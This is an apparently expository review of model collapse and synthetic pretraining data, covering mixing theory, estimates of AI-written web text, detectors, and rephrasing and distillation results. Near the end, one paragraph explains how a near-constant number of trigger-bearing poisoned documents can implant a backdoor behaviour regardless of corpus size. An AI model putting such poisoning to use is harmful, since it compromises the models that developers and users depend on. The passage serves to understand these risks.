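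When the real share is below one half, the inflow of real data determines how fast the error shrinks. Raising the share above one half doesn't improve the exponent further, because sampling error shrinks only as t^(−1/2) even when all the data is real.

This differs from accumulation without new human data, where the error stops growing but never goes away. It also differs from the earlier result, where one real data point in every round can prevent collapse, but the training loop discards old data and accuracy stops improving.

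### A constant share of poor data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most pessimistic result about mixtures of real and synthetic data. It defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. For regression models, it finds that as the total amount of training data grows without limit, the error generally doesn't keep falling as it would with real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

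Suppose 1% of the data have a mean that is wrong by one standard deviation σ, and the rest are correct. If N is the total number of samples, the average squared error of the estimated mean is roughly

σ²/N + (0.01 · σ)² = σ²/N + 0.0001 σ²

With 10,000 samples, the two terms are equal. With a million, real data alone would give an error of 0.000001 σ², but the mixture gives about a hundred times that. Adding more of the same mixture will barely reduce the error. Halving the synthetic data's weight still leaves a quarter of the second term, so Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that reweighting generally doesn't solve the problem unless it removes almost all of the synthetic data.

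The theory also predicts that a larger model can degrade more. This trend can reverse beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

They also report harm from as little as 1% synthetic data in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. The bound for an ideal learner limits the extra loss to 0.01 nats per text when 99% of the texts are real, which is too small to notice in the loss per token. A larger effect must therefore come from the limits of the model or its training. Linear regression has to average conflicting labels, but a sufficiently flexible language model can learn that there are two kinds of text.

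In larger pretraining experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the results depended on the kind of synthetic text. Mixtures with rephrased web text lowered validation loss faster than natural text alone. Mixtures with newly generated textbook-style text led to notably higher loss on several kinds of text, especially with small amounts of data. The experiments covered only one round of training, so they tested a constant share of synthetic data but not repeated training on model output.

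Kazdan and colleagues also tested mixtures of real and synthetic data in a single round of training. They generated 55,000 usable responses with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and trained the base model on different combinations of these and real examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic examples helped, and adding about 1,000 worked best. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. Some datasets of only real examples produced better models than mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

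Both the number and the share of real examples mattered. Separately, the number explained 59% of the variation in loss and the share explained 34%. At least in fine-tuning, then, a developer with plenty of good data would gain little from adding plain model output and could make the model worse.

### Definitions and assumptions

Part of this dispute comes from the eight definitions of collapse. After ten rounds, the accumulate loop has 1.55 times the first model's error. This counts as collapse if any increase does, but not if the error must grow without limit. It also doesn't count under the definition based on scaling, because ten times as many samples per round would still cut the error to about a tenth.

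The choice of comparison can matter even more. By round 10, the collection is ten times its original size. If all of it were real data, the error of a Gaussian mean would be a tenth of the first model's. In the accumulate loop, the error is instead 1.55 times the first model's, which is about 15 times as large as with all real data, and this ratio keeps growing. The result can reassure someone worried that model output will ruin future models, but not someone hoping to substitute it for human text.

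Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagree with *Strong Model Collapse* on more than wording, because the two analyses make different assumptions about the gap between model output and real data. In the accumulate loop, the gap comes from sampling, so it shrinks as each batch grows. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues assume a gap that stays the same however much data there is. For the same share of synthetic data, larger samples should therefore remove the damage under the first assumption but not under the second.

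Real language models probably have both kinds of gap. The loss of question marks and the spread of connectives in Liu's GPT-2 experiments were too large and too consistent to be sampling noise, and a low temperature or beam search changes the distribution by design. These errors are closer to the second assumption. The TinyStories results suggest that keeping the original text limits them well for a few rounds, even at a temperature of 0.3, at least as measured by average loss.

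### Models that train on one another

The web contains text from many models, and developers also train some models on the output of others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these relationships as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first. A stable source is either natural data or a frozen model, which is no longer updated. In this paper, a model has collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

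Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A model that is still learning collapses if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so does every model that learns from it, directly or through others. The rest do not collapse. The proof covers linear regression and, with large samples, a broader class of estimators.

In one of their examples, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's training data are real. But the theorem describes the limit after infinitely many rounds, and the damage can take a long time to matter. If 90% of the fourth model's data are real, it inherits a tenth of the drift in the model it learns from, and so a hundredth of the squared error. Suppose that model drifts as fast as the replace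 loop with 100 samples. After 100 rounds, the fourth model has inherited a squared error of 0.01 σ₀², no more than the sampling error of 100 real samples.

In another example, four models train on the output of a frozen fifth model, and none of them collapses. If the fifth model starts training on the output of one of the others, it is no longer a stable source, and all five collapse, including one that also trains on natural data. A model that trains entirely on synthetic text avoids collapse if the text ultimately comes only from stable sources. Like a fixed corpus, a frozen model passes on its mistakes, but they do not grow.

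*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* generalises the stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues to networks in which every model also keeps its own real data. Stability depends on how much each model amplifies an error it receives, and on whether the error grows as it passes around a cycle of models. Using more synthetic data or connecting the models more strongly makes stability harder to guarantee.

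Even a stable network can lose variety, because its models become more alike. Suppose two models estimate the means of different real populations, a and b, and each also trains on the other's output, with λ units of it per unit of real data. Each settles at a weighted average of its own population's mean and the other model's mean, and the difference between them becomes

(a − b)/(1 + 2λ)

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, only a third of the original difference remains. Neither model drifts further, and both still have all their real data.

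## How much of Common Crawl is still written by people

Most pretraining corpora start with web text, which now comes from both people and many models. To find out how much of it people still write, researchers usually use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008. About once a month, it fetches a few billion pages and publishes them as a snapshot, with an index of addresses and a map of the links between sites. The snapshots leave out most pages behind a login or paywall.

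### From a crawl to a training corpus

An archived page is HTML, with menus, advertisements and cookie notices around the main text. Developers extract this text, keep the languages they want, drop pages that are too short or don't read like prose, and remove duplicates.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) applied similar steps to a sample of 50.3 million pages archived between 2020 and 2026. Of all pages, 92% had some English text, but only 32% had at least 200 tokens of it. A quality filter from Dolma, designed for training data, reduced this to 27%. That filter drops lines that don't end in punctuation and rejects texts with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. Removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 21%.

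None of these steps checks who wrote the text. Language models usually write punctuated prose in common words, so their text should pass at least as easily as a typical web page. A filtered corpus may therefore contain a higher share of AI text than the raw crawl.

### One page in ten, or one in four

For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language Common Crawl pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored the text with Open Pangram, a freely available detector whose scores range from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and counted 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or editing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2.

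Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%. But according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code, and these pages are not a random sample of the web. For example, news articles and blog posts are more likely to be dated than a plumber's home page. The 35% therefore can't be applied to all pages published since ChatGPT's release.

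The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when there was hardly any AI text to find. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well they agree on AI text, because most pages are human and both models usually classify them as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If the two models flag about the same number of pages, these numbers imply that they agree on slightly fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flags. Such errors can largely cancel in an average, but they matter when removing individual pages.

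*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The study used 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls since 2019, in all languages and with at least 500 characters of main text. For English pages alone, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's, although both teams relied mainly on Open Pangram.

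A small part of the gap comes from correcting for the detector's errors. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of human pages it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = s · p + f · (1 − p)

On one English benchmark, Open Pangram caught 72% of AI texts. Correcting Pew's 10% with that figure and f = 1% gives about 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences. Pew did not limit its sample to longer pages, and it used all the text on a page, including any menus and notices around the article. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and used a different threshold. Their version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, far more than Pew's did. It is hard to say how much each choice contributes.

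The researchers had good reason to treat those early flags as errors, because Pangram's newest commercial model flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Their estimate for other languages, 17.0%, is less certain because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts in a benchmark. The estimate therefore assumes that the detector missed nearly two thirds of the non-English AI pages, and the researchers inferred the number of those pages from its miss rate. That rate comes from a single collection of texts by models from around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the validation data covers.

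Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector on pages with English text: Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. According to their fitted model, Binoculars distinguished AI pages from human ones hardly better than chance, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Their 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the structure of their model. The gap between their English estimate and Pew's is a better guide to the uncertainty.

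The two studies agree on where AI text is most common. In the table, Pew's figures are the shares of pages flagged, while Visokay and colleagues' figures include their corrections.

| Domain | Pew, second half of 2022 | Pew, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.6% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

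Pew's 2026 figure for .gov amounts to about five flagged pages out of 669, so small changes in that row mean little. The difference between .gov and .com is too large to be chance, and Visokay and colleagues still find most of it when they compare pages similar in language, length and position in the web's link network.

They measured each site's centrality with PageRank, which ranks a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central 90% of sites. The less central group includes small businesses, local clubs and personal pages, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Part of the argument for training on human text is that the web has a long tail of unusual writers, and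 AI text is spreading fastest on the kinds of sites where they would be found.

On either estimate, people still write most of the pages in a crawl. However, both studies' counts of AI text can include human writing that was edited with AI. If a person writes up a local football match and asks a chatbot to improve the wording, the page may count as AI text even though its facts came from someone who saw the match.

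### New sites and new articles

AI-generated text makes up a larger share of recent text, but the estimates count different things. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, a preprint from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they sampled English-language sites archived between August 2022 and May 2025 and found that about 35% of new ones were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025.

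This is the same percentage as Pew's for dated pages, and Pew describes the findings as broadly in line. The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers pages from the whole period since ChatGPT's release as they stood in July 2026, while the preprint's covers sites that were new in 2025. Both teams also used detectors from Pangram, so their results could share errors.

He and Govindan used Binoculars instead, and estimated only how many sites had prose written mostly by AI. They judged each site by 15 of its pages, because a detector that is often wrong about one page can still be right about a whole site. In tests on sites of known origin, they misclassified only 0.12% of human-written sites as mostly AI-written. They dated each site by the earliest archived page in their sample. Among sites from the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly AI-written. The share rose to 25.0%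 for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026.

The fall may not be real. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the newly overhauled AI builder from the web-hosting company Wix, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every test site they made with several of 2026's strongest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

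Firms that sell search-engine optimisation publish the highest estimates of how much online text AI writes. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* cites one such firm, Graphite, which estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI. He and Govindan criticise earlier studies of this kind for opaque methods and unrepresentative samples. These firms' customers also publish articles in bulk, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of page.

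### Snapshots and successive crawls

The text of a Common Crawl snapshot doesn't change after publication. A model that trains on the August 2026 snapshot can't alter it, so the training target stays fixed even if other models wrote a quarter of the pages. A snapshot from 2021 also can't contain the output of any model built later.

New crawls of the web collect chatbot-written text that people have published, and developers then train the chatbots' successors on it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

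This loop is looser than the ones in laboratory experiments because people decide which answers to publish and often correct them, the text comes from several companies' models, and older pages stay online. Developers can also pool old and new crawls. If AI text spread at a steady rate within each of those two periods, AI pages make up about 12% of the 36 crawls since ChatGPT's release, on average, and about 7% of all 71 crawls. Removing duplicates would raise the 7% figure, because a page from 2015 that appears in fifty crawls would count only once.

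The share of new text written by people matters most for future training. In the theory of mixed data, errors shrink more slowly once less than half of each round's new data is real, and the highest estimates of the AI-written share of new English articles are close to half. The theory assumes that all the AI text comes from the latest model and that nobody has checked it, so the web could probably contain more than half AI text before errors began to shrink more slowly.

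These measurements don't show whether AI text in recent crawls already makes models worse. None of the studies pretrained otherwise identical models on crawls from before and after 2022, and even that comparison would be hard to interpret because the crawls differ in other ways. The newer crawl covers later events, some sites have disappeared or begun to block crawlers, and benchmark questions have had more time to leak onto the web. A cleaner test would train two models on the same recent crawl, one after removing the pages that a good detector flags and the other after removing the same number of similar pages at random.

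### Old crawls, trusted sites and detectors

The simplest way to avoid AI text is to keep using old snapshots. But a crawl from 2021 contains nothing about later laws, software or discoveries, and old snapshots add no new human writing to a corpus that has to grow. They also contain some machine-generated text. Research cited by He and Govindan shows that much of the web in less widely used languages was machine-translated, and Visokay and colleagues note that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text before 2022.

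Developers could instead take new crawls and keep only pages with an early date. Pew's sample shows that this would discard at least 85% of a crawl for lack of a date, and the corpus would be just as stale. Software can guess missing dates from other parts of a page, but publishers sometimes give false dates. When He and Govindan used such a tool, they had to discard 2.5% of pages because the date was clearly wrong, for instance later than the day Common Crawl captured the page.

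Limiting newer text to sites that existed before ChatGPT would not reliably keep out AI writing, because established sites change too. He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites and found that the newer pages looked distinctly more like AI text on 14% of them. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a shift. Some old addresses have also changed hands. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

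Selecting universities, governments and other central sites reduces the AI share further, but it also excludes less central sites, such as a rabbit breeder's. The two least central groups in the study by Visokay and colleagues hold 70% of all eligible pages, and most of those pages are still written by people.

A detector can in principle keep them. The next table applies Open Pangram's error rates to 1,000 pages of each kind, using Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026. It assumes that the detector catches the same share of AI text on the web as on their benchmarks and that its false alarms are as common as on pages from before 2022.

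| 1,000 pages | AI pages | AI pages removed | Human pages removed | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 328 | 236 | 30 | 13% |
| English and another language | 202 | 145 | 227 | 9% |
| Other languages only | 170 | 62 | almost none | 12% |

For English pages this is a reasonable trade-off. On bilingual pages, the filter would remove more human text than AI text, because the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of those from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. The detector from He and Govindan misclassified a site that hosts the Bible as AI text, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can easily predict its text. The AI text that the filter misses is not a random sample either, and much of it probably comes from the newest models, whose writing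 the open detectors recognise least often.

Commercial detectors do better. Pangram's correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test by He and Govindan, half of them from the new Wix sites that Binoculars had missed. The test cost about $100. An average crawl has 1.6 billion pages with enough text to judge, so checking them all at the same price per page would cost about $120 million. Open Pangram is much cheaper to run. At the 30 texts a second that Visokay and colleagues measured, a single machine would need about 20 months to check one crawl, but a company with hundreds of machines could do it easily.

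Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector to select training data as they fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over several rounds on unlabeled mixtures of human and model text. The detector estimated how likely each text was to be human, and the researchers sampled a new training set that favored the more likely texts. Unlike deleting every suspicious text, this can keep human texts that the detector misjudges. It works only if the estimates are realistic, so they also adjusted the detector to make it less overconfident. They report that the method prevented collapse in both models and improved performance when the mixture contained enough human text.

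The result is encouraging, but the detector was tested on text from only two small models, and the web contains text from hundreds of model versions and settings. Settings strongly affect how much a model deteriorates. In loops without a detector, where models wrote all the continuations, SmolLM2's perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8 over nine rounds of plain random sampling, but it rose to 90 when the model always chose the most probable token. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59 even with plain sampling. A developer who finds a model-written page on the web can't tell which settings were used to generate it.

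### Many pages, fewer authors

The case for web text also assumes that a crawl has many independent authors, whose errors partly cancel. He and Govindan found signs that many AI-written sites are not independent of each other. In one group they traced, 18 sites share an advertising account and hold more than 290,000 posts on food, homes and lifestyle. Each site covers one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to one invented author.

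Sites with different owners can still use the same model, and so share patterns in their writing. Pew found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the frequency of em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. The frequency of words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also more than doubled, but nearly all of that increase came before early 2024. The share of .com pages that the detector flagged more than doubled after that, so a filter based on the vocabulary of 2023 would miss much of the later text. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text on the web and, according to The Decoder, found support for two: that the content of websites has become more uniform, and that its tone has become more positive.

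A rough calculation shows how much shared habits can matter. Suppose that k models write a share s of the pages in equal parts, that all pages from one model lean the same way, and that every other page has its own author. Suppose also that the models' leanings vary around the human average as much as those of individual writers do, with variance σ². The average of N pages then has an expected squared error of

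σ² · [s²/k + (1 − s)/N]

As the crawl grows, the second term approaches zero but the first does not change, so even a billion pages would not reduce the error below the first term. With s = 24% and five models, that term is 0.0115 σ², the error expected from 87 independent writers.

For most purposes, 87 writers are plenty. The calculation also exaggerates the problem, because a model writes differently for different users. But s varies by subject. If models wrote nearly all of a corpus's text about an obscure product, s is close to 1 for that subject, and the corpus effectively has five authors on it.

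An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a near-constant number of malicious documents can implant a behaviour in a language model, whatever the size of the corpus. The number need not grow with the corpus because attackers usually pair the behaviour with a trigger, a phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere. If 300 pages contain the trigger, they make up 0.03% of a corpus of a million pages and 0.00003% of a corpus of a billion, but in both cases they are the only pages that show what follows that phrase. A model that learns the behaviour has moved towards the distribution of its corpus, as the loss identity implies it should.

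Ordinary AI text has no trigger and no such purpose, but it can also make up nearly all of a corpus's text on a narrow enough subject. If that text is wrong about eggs, for example, a billion human-written pages on other subjects won't correct the mistake.

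## Pretraining corpora written partly by models

Developers also add model-written text to their corpora on purpose, mainly because human text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the growth of training sets with an estimate of all public human text. It forecasts that, if current trends continue, training sets will be about as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032, though this could happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) still relies on the 2024 version of this forecast.

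Developers would keep all the text they have, but they would have little to add as their models grow. According to a standard scaling rule that Yu and Xiong use, training a model with a hundred times as much computation requires about ten times as much text. A developer whose corpus is just large enough today would have about a tenth of the text needed for that model.

### Reading the same text again

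The simplest response is to train on the corpus several times. Yu and Xiong cite 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the gains from repetition shrank after about four epochs.

The loss identity helps explain why. On the first pass, each batch is new to the model, so it works like a fresh sample of human writing, and on average the updates move the model towards human writing in general. On later passes, the model has already adapted to these texts, and further training moves it towards the sample itself, including its gaps and chance quirks. The training loss keeps falling, but the loss on other human text levels off and can then rise. Yu and Xiong saw this in small models, whose performance got worse soon after repetition stopped helping. A fixed corpus remains a stable target, but after enough passes it is a poor substitute for human writing as a whole.

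Training on the same text twice lowers benchmark scores only slightly. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares two models with a billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens in total. The model trained on 10 billion tokens twice averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks, and the one trained on 20 billion different tokens averaged 46.2%. DatologyAI sells a data-curation platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that curated synthetic text works, but that interest matters more for its other results than for this one.

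### Where the outside signal comes from

When repeating existing text is not enough, developers can produce new text in three main ways, which differ in what they bring in from outside the model being trained.

**Rephrasing** starts from a human document. DatologyAI traces its use on web text to *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). In Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the procedure for factual text runs as follows:

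1. Split a long document into segments.
2. Have a language model rewrite the segments one after another, with the surrounding context in view, in a style or from a perspective that the prompt specifies.
3. Join the rewritten segments.
4. Check that the result still means the same as the original.

The model rewords a human document but takes the facts from it. Returning to the original each time also keeps errors from compounding. If a model gets 1% of the facts wrong whenever it rewrites a text, ten versions made from the original each contain about 1% errors. If each version is instead a rewrite of the one before, nearly 10% of the facts would be wrong by the tenth.

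In **textbook-style generation**, people supply little more than the topic. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere drew keywords from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write textbooks for various audiences. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. The facts come from the model's parameters, and so indirectly from its training text, but the textbooks can lack facts the model failed to learn and include ones it made up.

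**Distillation** uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a student model. At this scale, the student usually trains on text the teacher wrote, such as worked solutions that the student could not have produced itself, and it learns the teacher's mistakes along with its abilities.

These methods overlap. Training on a textbook written by a much larger model is also distillation, and a rephraser can add facts not in its source. Some developers avoid other companies' models. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, "without distillation from third-party models" and reports 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A strong model evidently doesn't need text from a competitor's model, but it is unclear from the statement how much text Microsoft's own models contributed.

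### Rephrasing compared with repetition

Kimi Team compared training on original and rephrased encyclopedia-style text. They continued training an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 in three ways and tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76% after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.94% after a single pass over each of ten different rephrasings.

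Most of the improvement, 3.6 of 5.2 points, therefore came from rewriting the text once, and the rest came from using ten different versions. Kimi Team do not name the rephrasing model, so some facts in the rephrased text may have come from that model. They were cautious with the final corpus and rephrased each large collection at most twice. The full run of 15.5 trillion tokens used an optimiser designed to limit attention logits and had no loss spikes, so the rephrased text did not make training unstable in the engineers' sense.

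DatologyAI ran a broader set of comparisons. In each, it trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, half of them human text. The table shows what made up the other half.

| Other 10 billion tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same human text again | 45.5 |
| Different human text | 46.2 |
| Continuations by an 8B model | 46.2 |
| Summaries by an 8B model | 46.7 |
| Textbook-style text from the Cosmopedia collection | 47.1 |
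| Rephrasings by a 1B model | 47.3 |
| Rephrasings by a 3B model | 48.8 |
| Rephrasings by an 8B model | 49.2 |
| DatologyAI's own method, BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

The continuations resemble the text in closed-loop experiments because the model wrote them by continuing human passages. In a single round, they did as well as additional human text. DatologyAI points out that the model had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so its continuations may have added new knowledge.

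Rephrasings by the 8B model did three points better than the same amount of different human text. The rephraser's general ability seems to matter little. When DatologyAI tried four models from different developers as rephrasers, the resulting scores were within one point of each other. The best score came from OLMo-2-7B, which itself had the lowest benchmark scores of the four. This is evidence against the idea that rephrasing works mainly by passing on a strong model's knowledge.

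Rephrased text may also help because it looks more like the tests. Many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, a format that is rare on the web. DatologyAI checked this by raising the share of natural conversational text from 3.67% to 50%, which improved scores by only 0.9 points. Format therefore explains part of the gain but probably not all of it, although conversational text such as forum posts and customer support pages is not much like exam questions.

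The company's headline result is less informative. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% when trained on a mixture containing BeyondWeb text, 61.1% when the mixture contained Nvidia's synthetic text instead, and 56.6% when trained on RedPajama, an open web corpus. The BeyondWeb model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model's score after 180 billion, a speedup of 7.7 times. But RedPajama is lightly filtered, and DatologyAI made BeyondWeb from a carefully selected part of a different corpus, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewriting and how much from better source documents. The table's rows for ordinary rephrasing are better evidence because the rephrasings and the repeated text came from the same 10 billion tokens.

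Variety mattered more in long training runs. When DatologyAI trained a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the advantage of question-and-answer rephrasings over RedPajama faded, while the advantage of BeyondWeb's more varied text kept growing.

### A generator that follows the model

In these experiments, the researchers generated the synthetic text in advance. In Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, the synthetic text depends on the model being trained. SynPro trains a model on human documents and rewritten versions of them until the model's loss on a reference set stops improving. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the generators that rewrote the documents, has them rewrite the same documents again, adds the results to the corpus and resumes training.

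The generators earn a reward for three properties of the text:

- *Quality*, as scored by a separate small model.
- *Faithfulness* to the source. A rephrased document must be similar in meaning and structure, and at most 25% longer. For other formats, such as questions and answers, a judge model decides whether the content is faithful. It agreed with held-out labels 95% of the time.
- *Influence*, which measures how much the current model's loss on the rewritten text falls after a brief update on the reference set. A large fall suggests that the text has something in common with the reference set that the model has yet to learn.

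Yu and Xiong tested SynPro on models of 0.4, 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, using a tenth of the human text that the standard rule recommends. They measured each method's benefit as the amount of fresh human text needed to match its benchmark performance. SynPro's benefit was 3.4 to 5.2 times that of repeating the corpus. For the two larger models, SynPro also outperformed training on an equivalent amount of fresh human text.

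Yu and Xiong acknowledge that this last comparison is not like for like. The reference set is FLAN, a collection of tasks with instructions, so the influence reward steers the generators towards text that helps with tasks. The fresh web text was not steered this way. The generators also started from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a finished model whose training corpus was far larger than the 4 billion tokens of human text available to the largest student. The faithfulness checks limit how much of that model's knowledge gets into the generated text, but the judge is wrong 5% of the time, so some could still get through.

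SynPro still bears on the claim about fixed data, because its corpus depends on the model being trained and so is not fixed. Yet Yu and Xiong found that the synthetic text kept the distribution of the human text instead of narrowing. Several parts of the system do stay fixed while the model changes, including the human documents, the quality scorer, the faithfulness checks and the reference set.

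### How much model text a corpus can take

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens to find out which mixtures work. Their baseline was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl, and they measured loss on text from the Pile and Wikipedia. One Mistral model wrote all the synthetic text in the main experiments. The table summarises their results for models with a billion parameters.

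| Synthetic share | Rephrased web text | Textbook-style text |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No significant advantage over Common Crawl | Notably worse than Common Crawl |
| 67% | About as good as a 33% share | Worse than Common Crawl |
| 33% | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data | Better than Common Crawl after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of text rephrased in a Wikipedia-like style was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

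Both kinds of text worked better mixed with human text than alone. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) similarly found that models trained only on rephrased versions of C4, a filtered web corpus, scored 1.8 to 5.5 points lower than one trained on the original. One likely reason is that rephrasing loses material. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model turned web documents averaging 1,243 tokens into encyclopedia articles averaging 708. The original documents were therefore included in the synthetic part of the training data as well as the human part.

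With 50 billion tokens of training data, the advantage of using one-third synthetic textbook-style text over Common Crawl shrank as models grew. Kang and colleagues also predict from fitted curves that large models trained only on rephrased text will perform worse than those trained on Common Crawl. These predictions extend to 400 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model they trained.

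More capable generators did not necessarily help either. Kang and colleagues had 3B, 8B and 70B Llama 3 models rephrase the same documents. The 8B model's text was more useful than the 3B model's, but the 70B model's text was no better than the 8B model's and was consistently worse in the Wikipedia-like style.

Models trained on model-written versions of web pages can predict human text better than models trained on the pages themselves, and the fitted curves suggest a reason. Each curve has a floor, the loss that a model would approach with unlimited data and parameters, and Common Crawl alone has the highest floor of all the mixtures. The entropy of the test text is the same for every model, so the floors must differ because of the remaining divergence between the test text and what each model learned. Unfiltered web pages contain a lot of boilerplate and junk, while the test text is fairly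 clean, so rephrasing may help partly because it cleans the corpus. Kang and colleagues compare rephrasing to aggressive filtering. A good filter might achieve some of the same improvement using only human text.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Common Crawl's single-word frequencies were closer to those of the test sets than any synthetic corpus's were, yet Common Crawl did not give the best results. The floors are also extrapolations, and some look doubtful. They place text from textbooks alone ahead of Common Crawl, although the textbook text did notably worse in the actual runs.

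The results also limit how far the theory in *Strong Model Collapse* applies. A constant share of rephrased text did not stop the loss from falling at the scales Kang and colleagues could test, whereas textbook-style text came closer to the theory's prediction. Rephrased text takes its facts and topics from a particular human document, which probably keeps it closer to real text.

### Scaling up distilled mathematics

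In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model distilled for mathematics keeps improving as it trains on more teacher-written text. They selected about 520,000 mathematical web documents and used them to produce up to 7.4 million questions with answers. One method extracted questions from a document or wrote similar ones. A second listed a document's concepts and combined them in new ways, and a third combined related concepts from several documents. A large Mistral model wrote the questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, wrote the answers.

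They then fine-tuned Llama models that had already completed pretraining, so the study provides little direct evidence about pretraining from scratch. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 48.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Nobody checked the answers in the training data. The outside signal came from the teacher's ability to solve the problems and from the human documents that determined their topics.

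Qin and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

error = B/(Dₗ + D^β) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, Dₗ accounts for what the model learned in pretraining, β sets how quickly additional data reduces the error, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted on smaller datasets correctly predicted the error with the largest dataset, which contained 4.5 billion tokens.

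The paper's best-known conclusion is that improvement slows after about 300 billion tokens. This is a forecast, since 300 billion tokens is 67 times the size of the largest dataset used. The paper also forecasts that at a trillion tokens the 3-billion-parameter model will score 83.1% and the 8-billion-parameter model 82.6%, even though the larger model was well ahead in every actual comparison. So far beyond the data, small errors in the fitted curves probably matter more than the differences between the models.

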